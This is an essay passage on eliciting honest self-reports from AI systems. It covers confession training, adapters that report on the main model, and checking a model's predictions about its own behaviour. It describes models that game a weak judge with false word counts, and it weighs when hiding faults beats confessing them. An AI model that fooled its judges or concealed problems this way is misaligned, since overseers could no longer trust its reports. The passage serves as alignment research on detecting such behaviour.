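The obvious remedy is to reward answers for being accurate rather than welcome. OpenAI's confessions do this by keeping the reward for accuracy separate from the reward for welcome answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates them further by training an adapter to report honestly and switching it off while the main model works. Training the adapter then can't change the behaviour it reports, which avoids the problem Blandfort and Pawar had with behaviour that changed during training.

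But a judge still has to score the confessions' accuracy, and it can be fooled too. OpenAI tested this by having the same weak judge, a model that was bad at counting words, score both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted the false count. During training, the judge became worse at spotting violations in the answers, while the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

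Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing which strategy is more likely to be rewarded in each case. If the model has a 10 percent chance of doing a hard task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the judge, trickery is the better way to earn the reward for the answer. In the confession, however, the model can easily tell the truth by pointing to the sentence and counting its words, and even a poor judge can check such a specific admission. As long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than 50 percent of the time, honesty is more likely to be rewarded than another attempt at trickery.

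A model can earn more by hiding a problem than by confessing it when the problem is hard to explain and easy to overlook. Suppose a judge would miss a subtle omission 99 percent of the time, but would understand and accept a full account of the problem only 90 percent of the time. With these invented numbers, the model earns more by confessing a few small faults and leaving out the large one. Giving the judge more time to think, or increasing the reward for revealing serious problems, would narrow the gap. OpenAI's experiment shows that separate rewards can work when the judge is weak, but the admissions were about word counts, which anyone can check once they know where to look.

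Predictions are harder to reward. A judge can't check a prediction such as "I would throw out the food" until the system faces that situation, and some of the situations that matter are too dangerous to try. Developers could reward accurate predictions about safe situations and hope that the accuracy carries over to dangerous ones. On present evidence, truthfulness carries over better than self-knowledge does. After learning to admit factual errors, Li and colleagues' model also admitted secret objectives, whereas the models that learned to predict their own behaviour improved only on the kinds of predictions they had practised. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed.

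The model in OpenAI's experiment lost nothing by confessing, but an evaluator asks about a system's goal in order to decide what to do with the system, and no scoring rule changes that. If a company scraps every system that admits to a dangerous goal and tries again until one gives a good answer, it is selecting for answers it approves of, even if its training never rewarded them. METR suggests responding to cheating by fixing the loophole in the scorer instead of penalising the model when a monitor catches it. The equivalent here would be to find and change the part of training that produced the dangerous goal, so that the company doesn't just end up with a system whose answer happens to pass.

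### From planted behaviours to broad goals

Researchers can check whether a model describes itself correctly because they usually planted the behaviour in question. The exploits METR found and many of the violations in OpenAI's tests were not planted, but they were specific acts that people could check against a record. Nobody has a comparable way to check a system's claim that it wants what is best for patients.

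The accuracy figures for planted behaviours are probably too optimistic for goals like that one. A planted behaviour is a recent change to a model that otherwise stays the same, which should make it stand out. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two concerning behaviours. The model described the behaviour in 22 to 26 percent of its answers when they added it after training the adapter, but in 8 to 10 percent when it had been part of the model from the start. A broad goal that a system acquired gradually over its whole training would be more like the second case.

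An AI system may also have no internal record of a broad goal to consult. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's tendency across many situations may exist only in how it responds to each of them. If so, a system asked for its goal has to infer one from what it knows about itself, as an observer would. This is their interpretation, and their experiments don't settle it.

An evaluator can still find out how far to trust a particular system. Before asking about situations that are unsafe to test, the evaluator could ask the system to predict its behavior in many that are easy to test, then run the tests and count the errors. The system's predictions should also be more accurate than a forecast based on how other models behave, since otherwise its answers add nothing. A good record in simulated kitchens would be evidence about other kitchens, but much weaker evidence about a hospital or a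 power grid.
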